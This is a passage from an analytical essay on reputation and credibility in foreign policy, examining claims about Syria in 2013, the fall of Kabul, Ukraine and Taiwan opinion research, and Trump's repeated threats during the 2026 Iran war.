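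Few of the claims about Syria were that specific. Carafano, in *The Obama Doctrine has officially collapsed*, wrote that Moscow might be the first capital to notice that Obama was "off his game", but would not be the last. He did not say what those capitals would do, or by when. Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage", as Zakaria recalls in *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*. That claim is hard to test, because over a generation there will always be some crisis to blame on Syria.

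The reverse is also true, because almost any event can be made to fit either side. Only one event in this table did not happen:

| Event | Explanation from supporters of a strike | Explanation from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Syria gives up its declared weapons | Assad feared an attack | Diplomacy achieved what missiles could not |
| Russia seizes Crimea | Putin had seen American weakness | Putin would have fought for Crimea anyway |
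| Russia leaves Crimea alone (did not happen) | Putin is waiting for a better moment | Calling off the strike did no harm |
| Syria uses sarin in 2017 | Assad learned in 2013 that he could | A strike in 2013 would not have destroyed the sarin |

The Western Journal's *Putin Humiliates Self in Front of Trump, Looks More Like Obama* gives the explanation in the last row, stating that Assad used gas again "for obvious reasons". Yet Syria also used chlorine a year after Trump's missile strikes. A supporter of force can say that those strikes were too small, and an opponent can say that strikes do not deter Assad, but the attack alone can't show which of them is right.

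*Selling Schelling Short* blames some of this on supporters of the strike, who appealed to hypothetical crises with different opponents in unspecified circumstances. It defends a narrower claim, that reputation matters most when the same two governments expect to confront each other again. On that view, any damage to American credibility should be clearest in Assad's later behaviour towards the United States, but that evidence is ambiguous. His forces' use of chlorine might mean that he still feared the American response to sarin, or that he had learned he could keep gassing people with a different chemical.

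### How opponents contest them

Ioffe contested the claim about Crimea by asking which observer had drawn the conclusion and which decision it had changed. These questions put the burden of proof on the person making the claim and expose steps that are easy to overlook. In the spring of 2014, for example, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, argued for bombing Syria to oppose Russia in Ukraine. Her proposal named Putin as the observer, but it required that he infer from an attack on Assad that the United States would take greater risks for Ukraine, where his own stake was much larger.

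Opponents also point to other signals from the American record. Obama mentioned that Ronald Reagan, whom people remember as tough, withdrew from Lebanon after an attack killed 241 American servicemen. He added that Richard Nixon dropped more bombs on Cambodia and Laos than the United States dropped on Europe in the Second World War, and still had to leave Vietnam. If observers consider the whole record, supporters of the strike have to explain why one cancelled strike would carry so much weight. They reply that Obama had made a public threat over Syria and Assad had openly defied it.

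Another objection is that restraint saves military means and public support for more important interests. The American Conservative argued that a war in Syria would have drawn attention and resources away from Europe, divided the allies and made Americans even less willing to get involved in Ukraine. Ball had similarly warned in 1965 that fighting could do more damage than leaving. In *Dovish Reputation Theory*, Schwartz tests a version of this idea with survey experiments on the public and British members of Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and military disputes, and historical cases. He finds that, other things being equal, backing down harms a reputation for resolve, but fighting can harm it too if it leaves a country visibly tired of war. A decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan had a similar effect by 2013, leaving Congress and the public wary of another war and making Obama's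 threat harder to believe.

Some opponents argue that restraint helped America's reputation, or that a strike would have hurt it. Obama, for example, worried that Assad would survive a strike and boast about it. Senator Tim Kaine said that Syria's surrender of its weapons was "deterrent credibility". Ioffe's source in the Russian foreign ministry praised the deal as very constructive work. But these arguments need the same evidence as the claim they reverse. Russia had never wanted the strike, so its praise for the deal does not show that it thought the United States more resolute.

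### Who finds the argument persuasive

Because the evidence rarely settles these disputes, it helps to understand why people take one side or the other. Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer studied this in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018). They used software to analyse text and ran survey experiments with vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that varied between participants.

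"A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs" found that the public does care about reputation, but that people disagree about what damages it. Hawks, who are readier to support force, worried that their country would look inconsistent. Doves worried just as much that it would look belligerent and too eager to intervene. A hawk could therefore think that calling off the Syrian strike had harmed America's reputation, while a dove could think that carrying it out would have done so. These beliefs of citizens about their own country help explain why politicians use reputation arguments, but they are not evidence that foreign governments think the same way.

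In her book *Who Fights for Reputation*, Keren Yarhi-Milo studied leaders' self-monitoring, a psychological term for how far people adjust their behaviour to manage the impression they make. In the chapter *Self-Monitoring, US Presidents, and International Crises*, she used a survey of historians to measure this trait in American presidents, then compared the results with the presidents' records in militarized disputes.

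High self-monitors were about twice as likely as low self-monitors to initiate disputes, according to a review in Inside Story. Ronald Reagan and John F. Kennedy, both high self-monitors, entered the most disputes, while Truman and Nixon, both low self-monitors, entered the fewest. The difference appeared among both Republicans and Democrats and remained after Yarhi-Milo controlled for historical and geopolitical factors. High self-monitors were also more likely to prevail, perhaps because their shows of resolve worked or because they picked disputes they could win.

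Another chapter, *Microfoundations*, reports survey experiments on 2,000 American adults and a representative sample of Israeli Jews, with almost identical results. Support for using force depended on the combination of a person's self-monitoring and their general attitude to force. Yarhi-Milo also examined crises under Jimmy Carter, Reagan and Bill Clinton. According to *Who Fights for Reputation*, in Columbia News, she concluded that hawks are not always more likely than doves to fight for reputation, because much depends on how much a leader cares about managing impressions.

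Other scholars raised objections in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10*. Michael Poznansky noted that, under the theory, some leaders should behave differently when the stakes are high, but the tests do little to separate high-stakes crises from others. Carla Martínez Machain questioned the assumption that high self-monitors take threats to the country's reputation personally. There is also a risk of circularity, because historians who know a president often made shows of force may be more inclined to describe him as concerned with his image.

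Counting disputes also gives a brief show of force the same weight as a major war. Truman, a low self-monitor, had one of the shortest lists of disputes, but it included the Korean War, which he justified largely by what other governments would conclude if the United States stayed out.

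## Afghanistan, Ukraine and Taiwan: does one retreat change expectations elsewhere?

On 15 August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul while American forces were still leaving Afghanistan. Russia invaded Ukraine six months later, and some American politicians said the fall of Kabul had led to the invasion. Senator Roger Wicker wrote in 2023 that Vladimir Putin had decided "the American star was fading" and felt confident enough to attack.

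Another common claim is that China will be more likely to attack Taiwan, the self-governing island it considers its own, if the United States looks weak over Ukraine. The American Security Project, a think tank, argues that if the United States abruptly dropped Ukraine to concentrate on Taiwan, Taiwan and China should expect it to drop Taiwan in the same way.

Both claims resemble the one linking Syria to Crimea, but this time researchers could test parts of each claim using surveys from the weeks and months around the events.

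### How the fall of Kabul affected opinion

Gallup was interviewing people in many countries for its World Poll when Kabul fell on 15 August 2021, and one question was whether they approved of the job performance of US leadership. Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, compared the answers of people interviewed in the 30 days before that date with those of people interviewed in the 30 days after, using a total of 17,258 people in 24 countries. If the date of an interview was effectively a matter of chance, the only difference between the two groups should have been that the second had seen Kabul fall.

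Approval was about 7 percentage points lower in the second group, partly because Gallup did more of its early interviews in some countries and more of its late ones in others. When Myrick and Marble compared people within the same country, the gap shrank to about 3 points. Their preferred estimate, which also adjusts for age, gender, education and the existing trend in approval, is a fall of 4.7 points. Approval had risen by about 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump that January, so the fall of Kabul reversed about a quarter of that gain by the 3-point estimate, or about two fifths by the preferred one.

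Approval fell in a large majority of the countries, and the researchers found no other major news event at the time that could explain the drop. Some people interviewed just before 15 August might already have been reacting to the Taliban's advance, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the interviews from 13 to 17 August and reached the same conclusions. They could not separate the effect of the events from the effect of the news coverage. The drop was also a reaction to how the Americans left, since people abroad largely supported the decision to leave.

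Gallup asked the same question about the leaders of Russia and China and found that approval of them did not rise. Several commentators had predicted that both countries would look more attractive as the United States looked worse.

Approval does not measure resolve, however. Somebody in Ghana or Mexico might have disapproved because the evacuation looked incompetent, or because the Americans left behind Afghans who had worked for them, and still have expected the United States to fight for Taiwan. Approval can even fall as perceived resolve rises. Many people abroad disapproved of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but it did not make the United States look reluctant to use force. Myrick and Marble treat approval as a sign of soft power, a country's ability to attract and influence others without coercion. They leave open which parts of America's reputation suffered and how long the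 damage lasted.

Their study therefore offers only indirect evidence, and only about how reputations form, because it shows that observers thought less of the United States but not that they thought it less willing to fight. The 24 countries included three NATO members (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) but not Ukraine, Taiwan, Russia or China.

### Americans expected more damage than East Asians reported

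D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko asked more directly about American commitments in surveys in the United States, South Korea and China in early 2022. Good Authority's *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (2023) describes the surveys. In each country, they reminded some participants about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and compared their answers with those of participants who got no reminder.

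The Americans who got the reminder thought that foreigners in general, and South Koreans in particular, would have slightly less confidence in US military support. The reminder did not discernibly change how willing South Koreans and Chinese thought the United States was to defend its allies in general or South Korea in particular.

Some participants also read that leaving Afghanistan might allow the United States to shift military capabilities to East Asia. South Koreans and Chinese who read this had more confidence in American promises than those who did not.

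The first finding is evidence against transfer, because thinking about Afghanistan did not make people in East Asia expect less of the United States in their own region. But by early 2022 most participants had probably known about the fall of Kabul for months. If South Koreans had all lowered their opinion of the United States in August 2021, participants with and without a reminder would have given equally low answers, and the experiment would have shown no effect. Myrick and Marble's method could detect a change of opinion as it happened, but their question was not about defending allies. Neither study rules out that confidence in American protection fell in 2021 and stayed lower.

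The finding about military capabilities concerns what the United States can do, so it does not show that the country's reputation for resolve improved. The finding has a precedent. According to Good Authority, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel found that America's European allies largely welcomed the withdrawal from Vietnam because they expected more money and attention for their own defence. This fits Ball's view of European opinion in 1965.

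Leaving Afghanistan may not have freed many forces. Montgomery (2021), in *Credibility Controversies*, pointed out that earlier reductions had left few troops there to move. The United States also planned to keep striking terrorists in Afghanistan from a distance, which could keep surveillance aircraft and even aircraft carriers from moving elsewhere. The participants in the experiment only read that a shift was possible, while the South Korean and Chinese governments could see whether any ships arrived.

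Montgomery also thought the debate should have focused on America's reputation for strength rather than for resolve. The United States had fought in Afghanistan for almost 20 years, which hardly suggests a lack of resolve. But it had failed to defeat a far weaker enemy or to build an Afghan army that could stand alone. Observers might conclude that it was worse at fighting than they had thought, even if they did not doubt its willingness to use force.

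South Korea also has a defence treaty with the United States, which Afghanistan lacked. Taiwan has no such treaty either, so people there may have had more reason than South Koreans to see their position as similar to the Afghans'.

The difference between Americans and East Asians recalls Press's finding that American officials worried about their own country's reputation but paid little attention to the Soviet Union's. A similar difference appeared after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Favor Aiding Taiwan Against China* (2022) found that 76% of Americans thought it likely that China would see the invasion as a precedent and be encouraged to attack Taiwan. Taiwan News reported a poll in which 25.5% of Taiwanese thought the war would embolden China to speed up its preparations to annex the island, while 62.4% did not. The questions differed, so the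 exact gap means little, but Taiwanese respondents were much less inclined to think the war would encourage China.

### Experiments on the Chinese public

Myrick and Wang tested three assumptions, which correspond to the three links, in a survey experiment in China in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. An account of a weak American response to Russia lowered participants' estimates of US resolve but did not change their attitudes toward Taiwan.

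Participants therefore did form a view of American reliability, but the effect that politicians warn about did not appear. They may not have applied that view to Taiwan because they thought the United States cares much more about Taiwan than about Ukraine. Or they may have expected a weaker American response over Taiwan too, but kept the same view about using force because that view rests on nationalism or on confidence in China's own army. If so, even a complete loss of American credibility would make little difference to what people wanted their government to do.

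Another pair of experiments suggests that a short text can change opinions about Taiwan. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) surveyed 4,008 people in China in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Each participant read an excerpt from Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. A control group read about a festival, and another group read about the Russian invasion. Two further groups read about the invasion and then about the West's economic or military measures against Russia.

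News of the invasion raised the share of people who supported using force against Taiwan by about 8 percentage points in both 2022 and 2023. Without that news, the share was slightly under half in 2022 and about 57% in 2023, though the question had changed. News of Western military measures offset much of the increase. People who also read about these measures were less supportive than those who read only about the invasion, by 0.17 on a five-point scale in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. The 2023 difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. News of economic sanctions had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

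In 2023 Aksoy and colleagues also asked separately about an outright invasion of Taiwan and about military coercion, meaning limited campaigns around the island to force it to accept unification. Compared with the control group, people who had read about Western military measures were not clearly more supportive of an invasion but were still more supportive of coercion. If the Chinese government reasoned the same way, Western help for Ukraine would do more to discourage a full-scale war than to discourage a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island.

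This apparent deterrent effect may have nothing to do with American resolve. The experiments suggest that news of the invasion worked partly by making people more optimistic about military success and more pessimistic about a peaceful settlement. News of Western arms might have reduced support for war by reminding people that a country with Western weapons is hard to conquer. That lesson would apply to Taiwan even if they learned nothing new about Americans' willingness to fight. The finding is thus compatible with Myrick and Wang's, because people can become more cautious when they hear that Ukraine is getting weapons without becoming more warlike when they hear that the American response is weak.

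The control group read about a festival, which may have put them in a peaceful mood and exaggerated the effect of the invasion news, as Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge. This does not affect the more relevant comparison, between people who read only about the invasion and those who also read about Western military aid.

### What Taiwanese polls can and cannot show

Taiwan has the most at stake in American credibility, and its pollsters have asked about it for years. This table collects answers to questions about whether the United States would send forces if China attacked:

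| Date | Pollster | Would | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | 65% | – |
| March 2022 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | 34.5% | 55.9% |
| March 2022 | Institute for National Defense and Security Research | 40% | 49% |
| April 2022 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| August 2022 | Institute for National Defense and Security Research | 49% | 40% |
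| February 2023 | Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation | – | About 46.5% |
| 2024 | United Daily News group | 49% | 42% |
| 2025 | United Daily News group | – | 49% |
| April 2026 | Democracy Foundation | Under 25% | 57% |
| August–September 2026 | United Daily News group | 47% | 43% |

The most striking change is the drop in confidence between autumn 2021 and March 2022. The Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation (TPOF) blamed the war in Ukraine in its *March 2022 Public Opinion Poll* (2022) and, more specifically, the lack of direct US military intervention there in its *April 2022 Public Opinion Poll* (2022). The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), Taiwan's military think tank, found similarly low confidence in March 2022. But according to Taipei Times (2023), an INDSR researcher thought that confidence had probably fallen because of the withdrawal from Afghanistan,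 and that continued American aid to Ukraine had restored it by August.

TPOF's explanation fits the dates better. The earlier figure of 65%, given in South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese now believe Japan is more likely than US to send troops*, dates from two or three months after Kabul fell. If Afghanistan had destroyed Taiwanese confidence, the figure should already have been low by then. INDSR's own March survey came a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Brookings' *The war in Ukraine is influencing how Taiwanese think about conflict*.

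Even so, the Ukraine explanation deserves some suspicion because it has been used for both the fall and the recovery in confidence. TPOF attributed the fall to the Americans sending no troops, while INDSR's researcher attributed the recovery to their sending weapons. TPOF's chairman also connected the recovery to the war when doubts about American troops had declined by 9.4 points in early 2023, as Taipei Times (2023) reported. All of this may be true, because people can be shocked by the absence of troops and later reassured by arms. But since the war could explain a change in either direction, the change alone is not enough to show that the war caused it.

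A longer series comes from American Portrait, a survey in which Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institution, asks whether the United States is a "credible country". About 45% agreed in 2021 and 34% in January 2026, according to Taipei Times (2026). The share who considered China credible rose from 11.7% to 17% over the same period. Kabul fell, Russia invaded Ukraine and Trump returned to office between the first and last surveys, and any of these events could have contributed to the decline in the US figure.

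Taiwanese belief that the United States would defend Taiwan fell by about ten percentage points after Trump's election, according to the political economist Wen-Chin Wu in APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*. German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* reports that 59.6% of people in a March 2025 survey did not consider the United States trustworthy, almost ten points more than a year before. About 44% of people in the same survey expected Trump to be less committed to Taiwan's security than Biden had been (Taipei Times, 2025). That expectation seems to be a judgment about Trump and what he says, not about an earlier American retreat. But the rise in distrust may also reflect other events in the year between the two surveys.

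The answers also depend heavily on party. World Journal's *兩岸關係調查／川習會後美對台軍售 台47%民眾沒信心* reports that in the United Daily News group's 2026 survey, 81% of supporters of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party expected American troops to come, while 70% of supporters of the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, expected them not to. Both groups had seen the same American behaviour in Afghanistan and Ukraine. Their opinions differ by far more than the national average has moved from year to year, so the average mostly reflects people without a strong allegiance, who may be reacting to the latest news.

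In World Journal's *兩岸關係調查／學者：台民眾對美態度 明顯兩極固化*, several scholars puzzled over the same survey. More people than the year before expected the United States to send troops, although Trump had begun making more negative remarks about Taiwan and 47% lacked confidence in continued American arms sales and military aid. One scholar found it contradictory to expect troops but doubt arms sales, because selling weapons is much easier than going to war. Another suggested that people were counting on Taiwan's advanced computer chips to guarantee its safety. If he is right, the rise in confidence had nothing to do with America's record.

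The polls in the table also can't be read as a single trend. The Star's *Trump effect?* reports the Democracy Foundation's poll from April 2026, in which fewer than a quarter of people expected the United States to send troops. The United Daily News group's figure five months later was almost twice as high. Opinion may have shifted, but the pollsters also put the question in different contexts. A researcher at the Democracy Foundation said its result reflected many Taiwanese people's doubts that the United States could handle the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait at once, which again concerns strength more than resolve.

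People can distrust a leader in general and still expect that leader to keep a particular promise. Lianhe Zaobao's *台民调：六成民众对特朗普维护台湾利益没信心* (2026) describes a poll from the end of September 2026 in which 60.3% of Taiwanese had no confidence that Trump would protect Taiwan's interests. Yet 58.3% expected him to approve a $14 billion arms sale to the island, so many respondents evidently held both views.

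The polls provide less evidence on the third link, whether doubts about the United States change what Taiwanese people do. In the American Portrait survey of January 2026, 58.7% said they would resist a Chinese invasion "at all costs" even if the United States sent no forces, and 56.5% said they would if it did. The gap is within the margin of error, so the prospect of American help had no visible effect on people's stated willingness to resist. Their answers may not match what they would do in an invasion, and Wu warns that answers about fighting vary with the wording.

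In another poll, in late May 2026, INDSR asked people how best to keep Taiwan secure. Anadolu Agency reports that 44.9% chose building up the island's own defences, 29.7% chose showing goodwill to China and only 11.8% chose closer defence cooperation with the United States. The low support for cooperation could reflect distrust of the Americans, but it could also reflect a belief that cooperation is already close, or that a country should look after itself in any case. To identify the cause of a change in opinion, researchers need an experiment or a comparison of interviews around one surprising event, like Myrick and Marble's. They cannot use annual polls to separate the effects of the dozen important events in between.

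### Do leaders reason like the public?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that no participant will decide whether to attack Taiwan. Aksoy and colleagues answer that public opinion matters even in China, because its leaders can lose support among citizens and the political elite over unpopular foreign policies. When Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Chinese warnings, many Chinese citizens were angry that their army had not done more. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine countries, and a large majority regarded Chinese public opinion as a significant factor in a crisis.

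This is a good reason to study the Chinese public, but public anger or caution could influence a leader's decision about war without showing how he himself judges American resolve.

Studies of elites by Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Renshon give some reason to think that results from ordinary citizens apply to political leaders, since both groups interpreted costly signals in similar ways. But their interpretations may differ when they have different information. Participants in Aksoy and colleagues' experiments read a few sentences from a state news agency, while Xi Jinping gets intelligence reports and military assessments, including assessments of American forces near Taiwan that the public hasn't seen. Press's archival work suggests that leaders with such information pay most attention to current power and interests during a crisis, so a distant American retreat might matter less to Xi than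 to the average citizen.

A retreat could also matter more than an experiment suggests. When deciding what to do about the Falklands, Costa Méndez brooded on British retreats that few Argentine voters would have thought of. An experiment measures the average change among thousands of people, while the decision to go to war may depend on one leader and a few advisers, and leaders differ in how much they care about displays of firmness. An average effect close to zero is compatible with a strong effect on a few people, possibly including the leader who decides.

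The objection therefore weakens the reassuring and the alarming results about equally. Anyone who dismisses Myrick and Wang's finding because Chinese citizens don't make foreign policy cannot then rely on Aksoy and colleagues to argue that arming Ukraine protects Taiwan. Comparing survey results with what governments did could improve on both. Myrick and Wang did this for a related question in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, which combines an experiment on the Chinese public with a study of how rival governments responded to an episode of extreme partisanship in the United States.

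### What is known about Moscow and Beijing

Russian officials publicly linked the fall of Kabul to Ukraine. Four days after the city fell, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that Washington would one day abandon its supporters in Kyiv as it had those in Afghanistan. This is better evidence than an editor's opinion because Patrushev was close to Putin, and his statement applies a judgment about American conduct in one country to another. But he was speaking in public and had an obvious interest in making Ukrainians doubt American support, whether or not he believed what he said.

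The timing weakens the claim that the fall of Kabul caused Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia first massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and in July Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Both came before the Taliban took Kabul. This doesn't settle the matter, because Trump had agreed in 2020 to withdraw from Afghanistan and Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The fall of Kabul could also have encouraged Putin to carry out a plan he already had.

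Putin also had more direct evidence, because Biden said publicly in December 2021 that unilaterally sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not on the table. Russian planners could rely on that statement to judge whether they would have to fight the US Army, much as Soviet leaders in 1975 could rely on the Senate's vote on Angola. The withdrawal from Afghanistan would have been more useful for predicting things Biden had not ruled out, such as how long the United States would keep arming Ukraine. No public Russian record shows anyone using it for that purpose before the invasion.

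Chinese state media responded as quickly as Patrushev. RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021) quotes the *Global Times*, a government-run newspaper, describing a "heavy blow" to American credibility. Duck of Minerva quotes a warning to Taiwan that in a war "the island's defense will collapse in hours and US military won't come to help". China would benefit if Taiwanese people believed this, so the articles are evidence of what Beijing wanted them to believe.

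The writing of Chinese specialists is more informative than the propaganda. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *The Russo-Ukraine War and the Perceived Global Power Shift*, expected Washington to play the "Taiwan card" more assertively after the invasion of Ukraine, so they did not take the absence of American troops in Ukraine as a sign that the United States would stay out of Taiwan's affairs. CSIS's *Can the U.S. Deter China?* discusses a Chinese expert who gave considerable weight to "second-stage deterrence", the sanctions on Russia and the supply of arms to Ukraine once the war had begun. He also acknowledged the quality of American intelligence and the growing losses that the West was imposing on Russia, whereas Chinese newspapers portrayed the war as going much better for Russia.

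These scholars are closer to the government than an online survey panel is, but they do not make its military decisions, and they can publish only what the state accepts. There is no comparable public evidence of Xi's own view. A sceptical article in Responsible Statecraft (2023) calls the link between Ukraine and Taiwan "illusory". That is too strong as a description of Chinese thinking, because at least some Chinese experts have used Ukraine to think about Taiwan. They concluded mainly that the United States would arm a partner generously and punish the attacker, but would not necessarily fight.

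China had not attacked Taiwan by October 2026. William & Mary's *Does Ukraine Offer Lessons for Taiwan?* reported an early 2022 survey in which more than 70% of international relations scholars correctly expected no attack within a year. As with Syria, though, both sides can explain the outcome. They could also argue over any later attack, because they disagree about whether the United States responded weakly in Ukraine by sending tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons but no troops.

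## The Iran war of 2026: repeated threats and one leader's record

The arguments over Syria and Afghanistan were each about a single retreat, but in the Iran war observers could learn from a series of decisions by one leader, mostly about the same dispute. After the United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, President Donald Trump repeatedly threatened, postponed and cancelled attacks. ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) counted seven withdrawn threats by early August.

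### From a promise to a blockade

In January, Trump warned that if Iran's government killed peaceful protesters, the United States would come to their rescue, according to PolitiFact's *Trump’s top 5 contradictions about the Iran war* (2026). The government killed thousands of protesters, and for weeks the United States did not attack. In his first remarks after the strikes of 28 February, Trump mentioned the killings and told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing was finished.

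The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil leaving the Persian Gulf. Trump made most of his later threats to try to get the strait reopened.

On 21 March he gave Iran 48 hours to do so or lose its power plants. AP's *How Trump’s deadline delays and threats escalated* (2026) describes how he extended the deadline by five days, then ten, then one. On 7 April he suspended the attack less than two hours before it was due. Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire and said it would let ships through during it.

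The table includes the main threats up to August, and most of the later dates come from AP (2026). "Modified" means that Trump acted, but later than he had threatened or in a different or more limited way.

| Date | Threat or promise | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Rescue protesters if the government kills them | No attack for weeks, then war on 28 February | Modified |
| 21 March | Destroy power plants unless the strait reopens | Three extensions, then a ceasefire on 7 April | Dropped, for a partial concession |
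| 21 April | Resume bombing when the ceasefire expires | Indefinite extension the same day | Dropped |
| Early May | "Devastating" force if Iran attacks Americans or shipping | Limited strikes on 7 May, after Iran targeted American warships | Modified |
| 17–18 May | A major attack | Postponed for talks; strikes resumed by 27 May | Modified |
| 11 June | Hit Iran "very hard tonight" and take over its oil industry | Cancelled within hours | Dropped |
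| 17 June | Resume bombing if the new agreement proves unsatisfactory | Strikes from 7 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships | Carried out |
| Mid-July | Strike power plants and bridges | Almost two weeks of daily strikes, including some on bridges | Modified |
| 1 August | Hit Iran "very hard" | Cancelled the same day | Dropped |

The July threat had no deadline, as ANI's *They Better Behave* (2026) reported. AFP's *Trump's shifting Iran war rhetoric, in his own words* (2026) reported the attacks on bridges.

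Trump's most criticised retreat was over Project Freedom, an operation to escort stranded merchant ships out of the strait. He announced it on 3 May and paused it on 5 May, about a day after it began, citing military success and progress towards a deal. Iran had just fired missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates. But the United States later returned to escorting ships on a large scale. In November, about two-thirds of Gulf producers' oil exports went through the strait in American-protected convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*.

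The ceasefires of April and June both collapsed, and since July the United States has again blockaded Iran's ports. On 1 December, Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement. Iranian officials said they had specific plans to force an end to the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), and Qatar said mediation was continuing.

### Claims about credibility

Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought the unkept promise to the protesters had been "in the back of his mind" when he went to war. In an interview quoted in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), she predicted a "seriously strengthened deterrence posture". She said nobody would now doubt that the United States would act when it said it would.

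Schadlow was guessing about Trump's motives, and his government also gave other reasons for the war, including Iran's nuclear programme. If she was right, the war was partly an attempt to repair a reputation, much like the *Mayaguez* operation in 1975. Her prediction that nobody would doubt Trump's threats can be at least partly checked. By the end of March, he had twice postponed an attack he had announced. By August, The National's *Trump's Iran U-turns feed 'Taco' narrative* (2026) was discussing critics' name for the pattern, short for "Trump always chickens out". Some people therefore still doubted his threats, but these critics were mostly commentators, and Schadlow may have been thinking of governments that had not yet challenged the United States, though she did not say which ones.

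Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, made the opposite case in *Dead Words, Dead Credibility* (2026). After the pause of Project Freedom, he argued that every adversary already knew whether Trump would act on his threats, and that the only remaining question was whether to take anything Trump said seriously. Kinzinger published this on 6 May, the day before American forces bombed Iran.

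Kinzinger mistakenly treated the credibility of American threats as a single quantity. Judging by Trump's record, an attack announced for tonight would probably not happen tonight. But Iran still had reason to expect strikes, because they had resumed within about a month of each of the halts in April, May and June. An Iranian general could reasonably have ignored a deadline while continuing to hide his missiles.

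Counting withdrawn threats also exaggerates how often Trump was bluffing. A threat is meant to change the other side's behaviour, so a government that carries it out after the other side has complied is breaking an implied promise. On 7 April, Iran offered at least temporary passage through the strait, so suspending the attack was reasonable. The extension on 21 April is harder to defend this way, because Iran had not yet produced the proposal Trump said he was waiting for. Trump's supporters describe the whole pattern as maximum pressure without an unnecessary war, but that describes his intention and leaves open whether Iran found the later threats as frightening as the first.

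### What Iranians seem to have concluded

Some evidence supports the first link, formation. After Trump cancelled the strikes of 1 August, Iran's defence minister said the country was "neither surprised nor passive", AP reported. This could mean that Iranian leaders had expected Trump to back down, although a defence minister would be unlikely to admit surprise.

Other Iranians drew a different lesson from the same events. Foad Izadi, an academic close to the establishment, predicted that "the cycle of attack, ceasefire, negotiation and attack will repeat", according to Iran International's *Iran’s Hormuz leverage complicates Trump victory claims*. He thought the war had hurt the United States too little to make it give up its long-term pressure on Iran, and he did not think Trump was afraid to use force.

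Iranian officials made a similar complaint about American promises. Geo News' *What's included in talks to end the Iran war and reopen Hormuz?* (2026) reports that they pointed to the decision to attack in February despite the ceasefire that had ended the previous year's air campaign. Both campaigns had begun without warning during diplomatic efforts, so Iran wanted some outside guarantee. The complaint is evidence that the United States had a reputation for unreliability. That is compatible with a strong reputation for resolve, because a government that attacks during negotiations is clearly willing to fight.

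It also weakens American threats, which work only with a believable assurance that complying will prevent an attack. If Iranian leaders expected an attack whether or not they reopened the strait, they had good reason to keep it closed, since the closure was their best means of hurting the United States in return. Trump made the problem worse in June, when he signed an agreement and said that if he did not like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

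The second link, transfer, is easy to establish for Iran, because the same two governments kept confronting each other over the same strait, and a lesson from March was obviously relevant in June. It is much harder to establish for other governments. Kinzinger wrote that China's leaders were watching the Persian Gulf as they decided whether to move on Taiwan, but he cited no statement from any Chinese official. He also expected Trump's conduct to embolden Russia and to encourage allies to rely less on the United States. He presented these predictions about what observers ought to conclude as descriptions of what they had already concluded.

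The evidence for the third link, effect, is also weak. ABC News judged in August that Trump's method of threatening and then pausing had not worked, but Iran had reasons to hold out even if it believed him. Its government was fighting for survival, and it wanted to keep control of the strait and have other countries recognise that control. In July it endured almost two weeks of daily bombing without accepting American terms. Disbelief cannot explain that, because the attacks were already happening. Izadi used his prediction to argue against reopening the strait too quickly. That would be an effect of reputation if Iran's leaders had followed his advice for his reasons, but no public record shows that they did.

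### How fighting can weaken a reputation for resolve

Schadlow and Kinzinger disagreed about Trump, but both assumed that acting on threats strengthens a reputation and failing to act weakens it. Joshua Schwartz calls this "hawkish reputation theory". In *Dovish Reputation Theory*, he accepts that backing down damages a reputation but argues that fighting can too.

In his theory, a war leaves a country's public and leaders weary, which makes them less willing to fight the next one. Foreign governments notice the signs of weariness and correctly lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

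According to Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which funded the research, weariness is more likely under any of four conditions:

- the aim is to change a regime, not just to restrain its behaviour abroad
- few direct security interests are at stake
- the human and financial losses are high
- the war ends in defeat

Schwartz tested the theory with the experiments, party manifestos and dispute records mentioned earlier, and with case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. His most important result is that the reputational damage from weariness can equal or exceed the damage a country avoids by standing firm. This does not mean that fighting usually backfires. A short, successful war might leave a country with more confidence and a better reputation.

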